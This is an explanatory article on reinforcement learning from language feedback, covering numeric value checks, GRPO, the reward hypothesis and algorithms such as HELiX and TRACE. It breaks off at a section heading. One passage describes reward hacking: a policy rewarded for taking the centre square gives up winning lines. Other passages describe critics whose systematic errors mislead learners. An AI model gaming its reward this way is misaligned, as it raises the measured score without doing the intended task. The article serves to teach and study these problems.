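# Reinforcement learning from language feedback, and why rewards and values stated in words are hard to verify

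## Rewards, value estimates and how numeric ones are checked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores each action, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers developed the method on games and control problems. Developers now also use it on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, after the models have learned to write from a large body of text. For these models, the score may come from a fixed test, such as a comparison with a known answer, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

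Reinforcement learning from language feedback uses text to do part of the work of numeric rewards and value estimates. The text may be a critique of an answer, a written assessment of how a game stands, or the reasoning of a language model that acts as a judge. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimate that the literature has grown from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred. They also point out that the field has no general formal guarantees yet about when feedback in words makes learning faster or its result better. They expect the bottleneck to move from producing feedback to verifying it.

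Verification is easiest to understand for numeric signals. Reinforcement learning has used them from the start and has standard ways of checking some of them.

### The basic quantities in a small game

Suppose a program plays crosses in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. The program's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. The *reward* is 1 when crosses complete a line and 0 at every other moment, so a draw and a loss both earn 0. An *episode* is one complete game.

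The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. In general, later rewards may count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A short game needs no discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return is then 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

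The *value* of a position $s$ is the expected return from that position, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. In this game, that is the probability of winning. The value depends on the policy as well as the board, since a careless player wins less often from the same position than a careful one. The true value is unknown, so the program uses a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return. A *critic* is a model that produces such estimates to guide the policy's training.

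Values at neighbouring moments constrain each other. The value of a position must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, averaged over everything that can happen:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

Suppose that in some position the policy plays the centre with probability 0.6 and a corner with probability 0.4, and that the critic estimates the chance of winning at 0.80 after the centre move and 0.55 after the corner move. Neither move ends the game, so the immediate reward is 0, and by the Bellman equation the value of the position should be 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70. An update that sets the estimate for the position to this figure is a *Bellman backup*.

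The *advantage* of a move is how much better it is than the baseline, here the value of the position. The centre has an advantage of +0.10 and the corner one of −0.15. Training turns these figures into changes in the policy. In the simplest family of methods, policy gradients, the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

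where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the move it made, and the gradient is the direction in which that probability grows fastest. A positive advantage pushes the probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size of the advantage sets how hard.

### The same quantities in a language model

When the program is a language model, the position is the prompt plus the text written so far, a move is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is a complete answer. Lambert (2025) describes two simplifications in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. Developers also almost always set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, because the reward scores the answer as a whole. Lambert expects that discounting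 may matter again as models take many separate actions in a row, such as running code and browsing the web.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed check. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). For code, the check may be a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Essays and advice have no such check, so developers can use an *LLM judge*, a language model whose verdict or score serves as the reward. A *critique*, written by a person or a language model, describes what is good or bad in an output and often suggests how to improve it.

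Developers also have a choice about the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that most early work on chat models followed, trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic predicts the return at every token, and its training shrinks the squared difference between those predictions and the returns that follow. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, has no critic. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes the advantage of answer $i$ from the group:

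$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The saving is large because, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, a critic is typically as big as the policy. Lambert adds that researchers have no established best practice for training a language model as a critic.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. According to *OR Else* (2026), how informative the estimate is depends on the group's size, the diversity of the rewards and the convention for computing the standard deviation.

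Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A lone correct answer among eight gets +2.65, while a correct answer in a group that is half right gets +1.00. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, which reduces those two figures to 0.875 and 0.5. He is not sure that this is always an improvement, since a single success on a very hard problem may be especially worth learning from.

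The group mean is a value estimate, since it predicts what the current policy will score on the prompt. It is calculated from observed results, but with eight answers it is imprecise, and the 0.25 above has a standard error of about 0.15. It also covers only the prompt as a whole. A critic gives an estimate at every point in the answer, but those estimates are a model's predictions and can be wrong.

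### Checking a numeric value estimate

The most direct check is to play on from the position many times with the same policy and average the returns. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for this Monte Carlo estimate, which is the plain average over $K$ sampled episodes:

$$V(s) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{n=1}^{K} G^{(n)}$$

Take the position to which the critic gave 0.70, and suppose that the program wins 58 of 100 episodes from there. The observed win rate of 0.58 has a standard error of

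$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

so the critic's figure lies about 2.4 standard errors above it. If the true chance of winning were 0.70, a result of 58 wins or fewer would turn up less than once in a hundred such trials. The estimate is probably too high. The same calculation shows how little 100 episodes can settle, because they could not tell 0.62 from 0.58. To bring the standard error down to 0.01 takes about 2,400 episodes.

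The result holds only if the episodes start from the position in question and come from the policy that the estimate describes. Starting from a chosen position is easy in a board game or in text, where a program can restart from any prefix, but much harder with a robot or a live customer. Lambert stresses that a critic's training targets move as the policy changes, so an accurate estimate can become wrong after the policy is trained further, even if the critic stays the same.

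A cheaper check needs only one step of play. The *temporal-difference error* compares the estimate before a move with the reward plus the estimate after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic rates the current position 0.70 and the next one 0.85, with no reward in between, the error is +0.15. A single error of that size proves little, since the opponent may have blundered. But over many visits to the same position, the errors should average to zero. If the average stays above or below zero, the estimates are inconsistent with each other.

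Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than agreement with results. The critic's 0.70 followed exactly from its later estimates of 0.80 and 0.55, so the temporal-difference errors at that position average zero. Yet the sampled games gave a chance of winning near 0.58, so the mistake must come from the later estimates. A critic that gave 0.9 to every position would show no temporal-difference error on any move except the last, where the actual reward arrives, so the check works only if it runs to the end of the game.

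A calibration check covers many positions. The program should win about 70 per cent of the time from positions to which the critic gives a value of about 0.70.

### Three questions inside the word "verify"

People who ask whether a training signal is verifiable may be asking any of these:

- Does the reward measure the goal?
- Does the value estimate match the returns?
- Does the stated confidence match the observed frequency?

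The checks above test whether estimates match returns or frequencies, but they don't test the reward itself. Suppose that a designer wants the program to win, but thinks the centre is the key to the game and gives a reward of 1 for every game in which crosses occupy it. The policy soon takes the centre whenever it can. The critic predicts a return of 0.98 from the empty board, crosses occupy the centre in 98 of 100 sampled games, the temporal-difference errors average zero, and the calibration is excellent. The designer still can't tell from these results whether the program wins. If it gives up winning lines to secure the centre, this is reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward without better performance of the intended task.

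The term "verifiable reward" can mislead because we can verify only that the output passed the check. A model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning still earns the full reward for a mathematics problem, as does code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. Such rewards are valuable because the same output always gets the same score and because the check often closely matches the goal. Judging how closely it matches takes argument and evidence from outside the training loop.

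When an LLM judge gives an essay 7 out of 10, no later event would show that the essay deserved a 6, so the score can't be checked the way the critic's 0.70 can. Software can still average the score, compare it with others and use it in the GRPO formula. Collecting marks from other judges or human readers is useful, but it measures agreement. The 7 becomes a prediction only if someone specifies what it predicts, for instance that seven out of ten readers will recommend the essay to a friend.

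A sentence, on the other hand, can be a perfectly good prediction. "Crosses will win within two moves unless noughts take the left column" contains no probability and no score, and a few moves of play settle whether it was right. Whether a signal is a number or a text is therefore separate from whether it has an observable outcome behind it:

| | An outcome can settle it | No outcome settles it |
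|---|---|---|
| Number | "0.70 chance of winning from here" | "7 out of 10 for style" |
| Text | "Crosses win within two moves unless noughts take the left column" | "Crosses have a pleasant, flexible position" |

Numeric estimates are easier to check than written ones when there is an outcome to compare them with. A program can subtract 0.58 from 0.70 without deciding what either figure means, and scoring rules can grade a series of stated probabilities. A person or model has to interpret a written forecast before marking it right or wrong, and vague wording makes that harder.

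The two kinds of number can also occur in one system. When a judge supplies the reward and a critic predicts it, the critic's estimate can be checked against the score the judge later gives. The critic may pass every numeric check even if nobody has tested the judge's scores. In that case, the value estimates are accurate, but their accuracy is not evidence about the quality of the essays.

### When a single number loses nothing

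The designer who rewarded the centre square chose the wrong number, but a better one was available. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that a suitable numeric reward exists for every goal. His *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numeric signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold.

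The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, which are records of everything an agent observed and did. Someone with a goal might, for example, judge whether an even chance of two histories is better than the certainty of a third. The first four conditions on these preferences come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of lotteries, though the paper mentions justice and mercy as virtues that people may be unable to compare. Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is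 exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these four conditions can be represented by a utility function $u$, which assigns every history a number so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. Because $u$ scores whole histories, a reward for each step still has to be derived from it. The change in utility at each step could serve as that reward, but it would depend on everything that had happened before.

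The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Put the same extra step $t$ in front of two histories. The strength of the preference between them may shrink, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends on the step and not on the histories. If the factor is 1, then a person who faces an even chance of either history does not care which of the two the extra step would delay. Their main theorem, which they also formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, establishes that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ exist such that

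$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front. This has the same form as the formula for the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. A developer might want the most helpful assistant possible, provided that on average no more than 1 per cent of its answers do harm. Option A has a helpfulness of 5 and a harm rate of 1 per cent. Option B has a helpfulness of 10 and a harm rate of 2 per cent, so the developer must choose A. If each is mixed equally with option C, which does nothing and harms nobody, the mixture with A has a helpfulness of 2.5 and a harm rate of 0.5 per cent, while the mixture with B has a helpfulness of 5 and a harm rate of 1 per cent. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the developer now prefers the one with B, and this reversal violates independence.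 Continuity also fails, because mixing even a little of B into A breaks the limit. Bowling and colleagues illustrate both failures with a small environment of two actions, in which the goal is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of a second at zero or above. They also cite earlier work by Csaba Szepesvári, according to which such a constraint generally cannot be built into a single reward.

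Other failures are easier to repair, by adding information to the state. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by luck, then chooses between 0 and 1 itself, and its designer very strongly dislikes variation in the total. The agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express this goal unless the state includes a record of the earlier payment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved more generally that some tasks have no step-by-step reward of this kind, and gave efficient algorithms that determine whether a given task has one and construct it if so. In one of their examples, the agent must take different actions in two states, but either action may go with either state. This goal also violates γ-indifference, and a richer state again solves the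 problem.

For language models, the fifth condition seems to matter less than the other four. A single reward for the finished answer can take the whole answer into account, so it does not have to be split into separate rewards for each token. Limits on averages across many answers are still a problem, as are values that people cannot compare.

When all five conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that some scalar reward ranks policies exactly as the goal does. It does not guarantee that a particular judge or test supplies that reward, and constructing the reward requires knowing the preferences first.

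The result also doesn't address how much a learner can find out from one score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) open *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* with Sutton's hypothesis and argue that it dates from a time when algorithms could use only scalar feedback. In their example, a critique of one response as redundant but correct and a critique of another as compact but full of typos both become a reward of 0.8. They add that remarks such as "I'm so happy" have no obvious numeric value, and that scores from easy and hard tasks are on different scales.

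Their example does not refute the hypothesis, because 0.8 is the correct reward for each response if the two really are equally good. But the scores leave out the advice to cut the first response and proofread the second. Feng and colleagues make a related complaint about policy gradients, which they describe as passive because the score can only strengthen or weaken actions the policy has tried, so the learner has to wait until a better action comes up by chance. A number can therefore specify the goal completely and still give the learner little information about how to improve. The case for using text in training rests mostly on that information.

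### Three uses of text in training

Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of the language feedback they keep. The methods that keep the most include the whole critique in the training data. Others keep less, using written judgements to select outputs or reducing them to a score for each step of reasoning. Those that keep the least record only which of two answers won. For questions of trust, it is more useful to ask what the text is used for, and it has three uses.

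A value estimate can itself be text. Feng and colleagues propose a *language value function*, in which a language model describes how good a situation or action is, and why. Instead of 0.70, the critic would write that crosses threaten both a diagonal and the left column and that noughts can block only one of them. Feng and colleagues define this text as a description of the episodes that could follow. They adapt the numeric methods to produce it, so a language model summarises several sampled games where a Monte Carlo estimate would average their returns. Because the text takes the place of a prediction about returns, it can still be checked against how the games turn out, but subtraction no longer gives the size of the error.

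Text can also be a hint for a better attempt. For example, the policy may read a critique stating that a function crashes on an empty list and should return early, then try again. Developers train it on the improved result, with or without showing it the critique. Luo and colleagues also use text as a hint. They train the policy to write the kind of response that would earn a given piece of feedback, then ask it for a response that earns praise. A hint need not predict anything. It works if the next attempt scores better than a second attempt would have without it, which developers can check wherever they can observe the reward. A false critique can pass this test by luck, for instance by drawing attention to the right line of code for the wrong reason. Tayal and colleagues also warn that models trained to accept critiques may follow them when they are wrong.

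The remaining use is reasoning before a score. Lambert reproduces the instructions for the judge in MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The judge must compare two answers and briefly explain its view before naming a winner or declaring a tie. It must also disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Luo and colleagues observe that when such a judge supplies rewards, training usually keeps the verdict and discards the explanation. The explanation can then affect the policy only through the verdict, so the reward is right if the verdict is right, however confused or shrewd the explanation.

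## What feedback in words must contain for an agent to learn from it

A critique can include advice that a score leaves out, but it helps a learner only if it is related to the reward and the learner can interpret it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models an agent that acts, reads text feedback and never sees its reward. The paper shows that informative feedback can make learning exponentially faster than rewards alone. This result depends on assumptions about the feedback that an agent with only the text cannot check.

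### A learner that never sees its reward

At each step $t$ the agent picks an action $A_t$ from a finite set. The environment produces a text $O_t$ and a reward $r^*(A_t)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent reads only the text. The task stays the same from step to step. Xu and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward that the agent loses by not taking the best action from the start:

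$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( R^*_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[r^*(A_t)] \right)$$

If the agent never improves, regret grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$. If it learns, regret grows more slowly and the average loss per step falls towards zero.

A *hypothesis*, written $\eta$, is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. For film recommendations, a hypothesis might describe a user who enjoys recent fantasy films. One hypothesis, $\eta^*$, is true, but the agent does not know which one. The agent does know the *reward mapping*, which converts any hypothesis into a reward for each action. In practice, an LLM judge could do this. The setup does not require the agent to know what feedback it would get under each hypothesis, because predicting people's exact words is difficult.

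The agent also has a *hypothesis verifier*, which compares a hypothesis with the feedback on an action and returns a loss $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means the two are consistent. Xu and colleagues liken it to a set of unit tests, since a hypothesis can be consistent with all the feedback so far and still be false.

Their example is a coin whose probability of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent calls heads or tails, earns 1 for a correct call, and reads "match" or "miss". The verifier gives a hypothesis a loss of 1 if the result is impossible under it, and 0 otherwise. If the agent calls heads and reads "match", the hypothesis that the probability is 0 gets a loss of 1, since such a coin never lands heads. The other two hypotheses get 0. If the feedback added that the coin seems to favour tails, it would carry more information, and a suitable verifier could also give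 a loss to the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5.

The remaining assumption is *unbiased feedback*. Averaged over the texts that the environment produces, no hypothesis may have a lower loss than the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a, O, \eta^*)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a, O, \eta)\right] \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and hypothesis } \eta$$

Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.1 and the agent keeps calling heads. The hypothesis that the probability is 0 has an average loss of 0.1, because one call in ten matches, while the hypotheses of 0.1 and 0.5 both have an average loss of 0. The true hypothesis ties for the lowest loss, which is enough. Individual replies can mislead as long as their errors average out.

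Because of the tie, this verifier will also never distinguish 0.1 from 0.5. This does no harm here, since calling tails is at least as good as calling heads under all three hypotheses.

### How much one reply can settle

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its *transfer eluder dimension*. This is roughly the largest number of actions an agent could take in a row with the reward of each new action still uncertain, despite the feedback on all the earlier ones. The dimension is 1 if feedback on one action reveals the reward of every action, and infinite if feedback reveals nothing about rewards.

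For the exact definition, suppose that a hypothesis $\eta'$ is true and produces the feedback. The *excess loss* $e(a, \eta \mid \eta')$ is the average loss of another hypothesis $\eta$ on action $a$, minus the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves there. It measures how strongly the feedback on $a$ would count against $\eta$. Now take a tolerance $\epsilon$ and some earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. A new action $a$ is *$\epsilon$-transfer dependent* on them if every pair of hypotheses with

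$$e(a_1, \eta \mid \eta') + \dots + e(a_n, \eta \mid \eta') \le \epsilon^2$$

also satisfies $|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon$, where $r_\eta(a)$ is the reward of $a$ under $\eta$. When the sum is small, the feedback barely separates the two hypotheses, and dependence requires them to agree closely about the reward of $a$. Otherwise $a$ is independent of the earlier actions. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is $\epsilon'$-transfer independent of those before it, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$.

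The main example is a reasoning problem with $L$ steps and $n$ options at each step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is correct. The table below gives the dimensions for $L = 5$ and $n = 10$, ignoring constants. The last column gives the maximum number of wrong attempts a careful learner could make before it succeeds.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | 5 steps, 10 options | Wrong attempts at most |
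|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | $n^L$ | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Place of the first error | $nL$ | 50 | 45 |
| Correction of the first error | $L$ | 5 | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a learner must choose one of ten options at each of five steps. If it is told only that its answer is wrong, it can exclude only the combination it just tried. If it is told that the first error is at step 3, it knows that steps 1 and 2 are correct and can exclude one option for step 3. It therefore makes at most nine wrong attempts per step. If it is also given the correct option, it doesn't have to search within the step. The speedup from more informative feedback can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With ten steps, a learner could need up to 10 billion attempts with right-or-wrong feedback, but at most 100 if it is told where the first error is.

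The gain comes from the information, which does not have to be in words. The position of the first error is a number, and a reward of 0.2 for every correct step before it would convey the same thing. Text is convenient because a critic can point to any kind of mistake without a scoring scheme designed in advance. But the critic has to know where the mistake is, and the dimension does not include the work of finding it.

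Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, apply the same argument to critiques and offer some evidence from real problems. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stopped improving under numeric rewards, using the 29 per cent of training questions on which it had failed all four attempts. The model solved 7.05 per cent of these questions when told only that its solution was incorrect, 6.88 per cent when also given the correct final answer, and 55.37 per cent when given a step-by-step critique from a model.

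The final answer probably failed to help because it does not show which step was wrong. The large gain from critiques fits the theory, though a critique that works through a problem may also reveal part of the solution. Only about 60 per cent of the critiques counted as valid, so critiques need not be perfect to be useful. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on its improved answers, which is one of several ways to use critiques to change a policy.

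### HELiX, an algorithm that eliminates hypotheses

To show that an agent can exploit such feedback, Xu and colleagues designed HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. It repeats these steps:

1. Compute each hypothesis's average verifier loss on all the feedback so far, and discard any hypothesis whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a threshold $\epsilon_t$.
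2. Look for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis, and take it if there is one.
3. If there is none, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward for some action, and take that action.

If the feedback is informative, acting optimistically in step 3 either earns the agent the high reward that the hypothesis predicts or gives it evidence against the hypothesis. In the coin game, HELiX never reaches step 3 because tails already passes the consensus check in step 2.

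Under the assumptions above, the regret of HELiX is at most of order

$$T^{3/4} \, (\log N)^{1/4} \, \sqrt{\dim_{TE}}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where $\dim_{TE}$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The bound on the average loss per step shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. Algorithms that see their rewards typically achieve $T^{1/2}$, for which four times as many suffice. Xu and colleagues attribute the slower rate to how little they assume about the verifier, and they recover $T^{1/2}$ when its loss is a squared error.

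They also prove, in their Proposition 1, a condition under which text is no harder to learn from than reward. Feedback is *discriminative* if, for some constant $C_F$, every pair of hypotheses and every action satisfy

$$|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \le C_F \, e(a, \eta' \mid \eta)$$

where $e(a, \eta' \mid \eta)$ is the excess loss of $\eta'$ when $\eta$ is true. In words, whenever two hypotheses disagree about a reward, the verifier must be able to notice. The transfer eluder dimension, computed with the loss multiplied by $C_F$, is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, the corresponding measure for learning from rewards.

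The coin example shows that this depends on the verifier as well as the words. For a call of heads, the hypotheses 0.1 and 0.5 predict rewards that differ by 0.4, but the verifier that checks only for impossible results never distinguishes them, so the condition fails. Suppose instead that the agent still reads only "match" or "miss", but the verifier scores these as 1 or 0, and its loss is the squared difference between the score and the match rate that the hypothesis predicts. If the truth is 0.1, the average losses are 0.09 for the hypothesis 0.1, 0.10 for 0 and 0.25 for 0.5. The excess losses of 0.01 and 0.16 are exactly the squares of the reward differences, 0.1 and 0.4, so the condition holds with $C_F = 1$.

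A problem with a large dimension can still be easy. If feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the other actions' rewards, the dimension is infinite, yet HELiX finishes after one reply because of its consensus check. Xu and colleagues leave open which measure would capture a problem's true difficulty.

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced the steps of HELiX with prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. They used no separate verifier and relied on the model to write hypotheses that fitted the game so far. The agent had 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships in Battleship, and 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares in Minesweeper. HELiX collected more hidden reward in both games than a baseline that wrote one hypothesis and one action per turn. It also did better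 than a version without the consensus check.

HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at about 96 per cent of steps. They caution that the method needs a model that can choose the best action under a hypothesis, score actions fairly and propose varied, plausible hypotheses, which current models may not always do.

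Their published prompts give some reason for the caution. The scoring prompt asks whether an action is "aligned with the hypothesis", which can differ from how much reward the action would earn. In one transcript the hypothesis is about a two-cell ship, but they describe the game as having ships of three, four and five cells. Also, the feedback in both games comes from a program that is always right, so the experiments do not test what happens when a critic is wrong.

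### Mistaken feedback and empty feedback

A small constructed case shows what a wrong critic can do. A user wants films from the 1990s, and the agent's hypotheses are the 1980s, the 1990s and the 2000s. A critic answers every recommendation by naming the decade that the user supposedly wants. The verifier gives a loss of 0 to the decade named and 1 to the others. The critic is right only 40 per cent of the time, but its errors may follow different patterns:

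| The critic's errors | Average loss, 1980s | Average loss, 1990s (true) | Average loss, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% name the 1980s, 30% the 2000s | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 60% name the 1980s | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When the errors are spread out, the true hypothesis has the lowest loss and survives, even though most replies are wrong. HELiX discards the true hypothesis if the errors all point to the 1980s and its threshold falls below 0.2. It then recommends 1980s films forever, and more feedback only adds evidence for that choice. The critic is equally accurate in both rows, so an error rate alone cannot show whether feedback is safe to learn from. The instruction to the MT-Bench judge to ignore the order and length of answers guards against errors that all favor the same kind of answer.

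A critic that praises everything causes a different failure. If the verifier treats "Great choice!" as compatible with every hypothesis, all the losses are 0. The feedback is formally unbiased, because the true hypothesis ties with the rest, but HELiX can't eliminate any hypotheses, the dimension is infinite and the regret bound guarantees nothing. If the verifier instead takes praise to mean that the action earned a high reward, the agent sticks with whatever it tried first. A single compliment for recommending a film from the 1980s is then enough to count as evidence against the true hypothesis.

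An agent that receives the same praise whatever it does cannot learn from it, whichever algorithm it uses. Partial monitoring is the mathematical study of learners that see a signal instead of a reward. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes a classification of such games with finitely many actions and outcomes, in which the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds is zero or grows like $T^{1/2}$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes games where regret grows like $T$ as hopeless, and gives the example of two actions with the same feedback. The agent in the formal model of learning from language feedback knows less than learners in partial monitoring, who know how actions and outcomes produce the signals.

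In an appendix, Xu and colleagues calculate how errors weaken their guarantee. If the average loss of the true hypothesis may exceed the lowest by up to $\Delta$, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per step. Before constants, an error of 0.01 adds about 0.1 per step, and reducing that to 0.01 requires an error of 0.0001. If the reward mapping is wrong by at most $\delta$, the bound grows by up to $2\delta$ per step. Ordinary noise averages out over time, but these per-step terms remain however long the agent learns.

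Xu and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but the guarantee weakens quickly. Adding an error of $\Delta$ per step to the main term of their proof gives a bound of roughly $2\sqrt{3 \Delta \dim_{TE}}$ on the loss per step. With a dimension of 5 and $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.77, close to the worst possible loss of 1. The agent may do much better, but the bound guarantees little. For the mistaken film critic, $\Delta = 0.2$ and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. HELiX must also keep its threshold above $\Delta$, or it may still discard the truth.

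### Testing an interpretation before adopting it

An agent can avoid some errors by testing feedback before relying on it. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, treat feedback as evidence about a user's requirements. When a reply seems to name a requirement, such as that a film be from the 1990s, their algorithm, TRACE, makes several recommendations that meet it and adopts the requirement only if no reply to them contradicts it. If each reply would contradict a false requirement with probability 0.3, the requirement survives five tests with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17 per cent.

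On a film recommendation benchmark, Li and colleagues replaced half of the requirements extracted from the feedback with false ones. TRACE succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, against 8 per cent for the best method that adopted requirements immediately. Without the false requirements, the figures were 90 and 23 per cent.

They also tested how much the content of feedback matters, using the code-breaking game Mastermind with three hidden requirements among 60 candidates. When TRACE could use the feedback only to detect contradictions, it succeeded in 74 per cent of runs and tested about 51 candidates on average. When it could also extract the name of a violated requirement, it succeeded in 99 per cent and tested 18. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' argument that a more specific message shortens the search.

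TRACE still has to recognise a contradiction correctly. Its theory allows for missed contradictions but assumes there are no false alarms. When Li and colleagues replaced the rule-based detector with a language model in the version of TRACE that does not extract names, the share of runs with at least one successful recommendation fell from 57 to 21 per cent.

A consistently mistaken critic breaks the same condition. If the critic names the 1980s 60 per cent of the time and the 1990s otherwise, the true requirement (the 1990s) would pass five tests with probability $0.4^5$, about 1 per cent, and the false one with probability $0.6^5$, about 8 per cent. Testing makes TRACE less likely to adopt either requirement, but TRACE is still more likely to adopt the false one than the true one.

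### Why the text alone cannot reveal the error

Another user might really want films from the 1980s and have a critic that names the 1980s 60 per cent of the time and the 1990s 40 per cent. This feedback would be unbiased, and HELiX would learn the right answer. But the agent would read the same mixture of replies as it did from the mistaken critic, so any method that uses only these replies and finds the right films for one user will choose the wrong ones for the other.

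*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of this argument. Its learner sees a situation, acts, and must infer a hidden reward of 0 or 1 from a feedback signal, such as a recording of brain activity. For any such environment, the paper describes another that produces identical feedback but reverses every reward. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), which introduced the setting, similarly argues that if a method that sorts feedback into natural groups without further assumptions succeeds on one problem, it must fail on another.

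An agent can notice when replies contradict one another or when none of its hypotheses fits them well, but random errors in honest feedback produce the same signs. The two film critics, for example, contradict themselves equally often. Checking for contradictions would also miss a critic that made the same mistake every time, because its replies would be consistent.

The agent therefore needs information from outside the feedback. Xie and colleagues use a baseline policy known to perform either clearly badly or clearly well. Their method finds two opposite interpretations of the feedback and applies one to the baseline. For example, if the baseline chooses at random and is known to fail mostly, but the interpretation implies that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the agent switches to the opposite interpretation. The agent must know which kind of baseline it has, because otherwise it could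 not tell which interpretation is right. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) also needs an assumption that distinguishes a reward of 1 from a reward of 0.

Observed rewards can do this too, and sometimes very few are enough. Suppose a film from the right decade pleases the user 90 per cent of the time and one from the wrong decade 10 per cent. If the agent recommends five films from the 1980s and someone records whether the user enjoyed each one, a majority of the five results identifies the right decade about 99 per cent of the time, which no number of further replies from the critic could do.

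## Value functions written as text

A written evaluation is easier to trust if its author has seen the results. In Natural Language Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), a language model reads records of games that a policy has played and writes an evaluation based on them. Feng and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 and revised it substantially in 2025. NLRL keeps the structure of ordinary reinforcement learning but uses text instead of numbers.

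### Why replace the number

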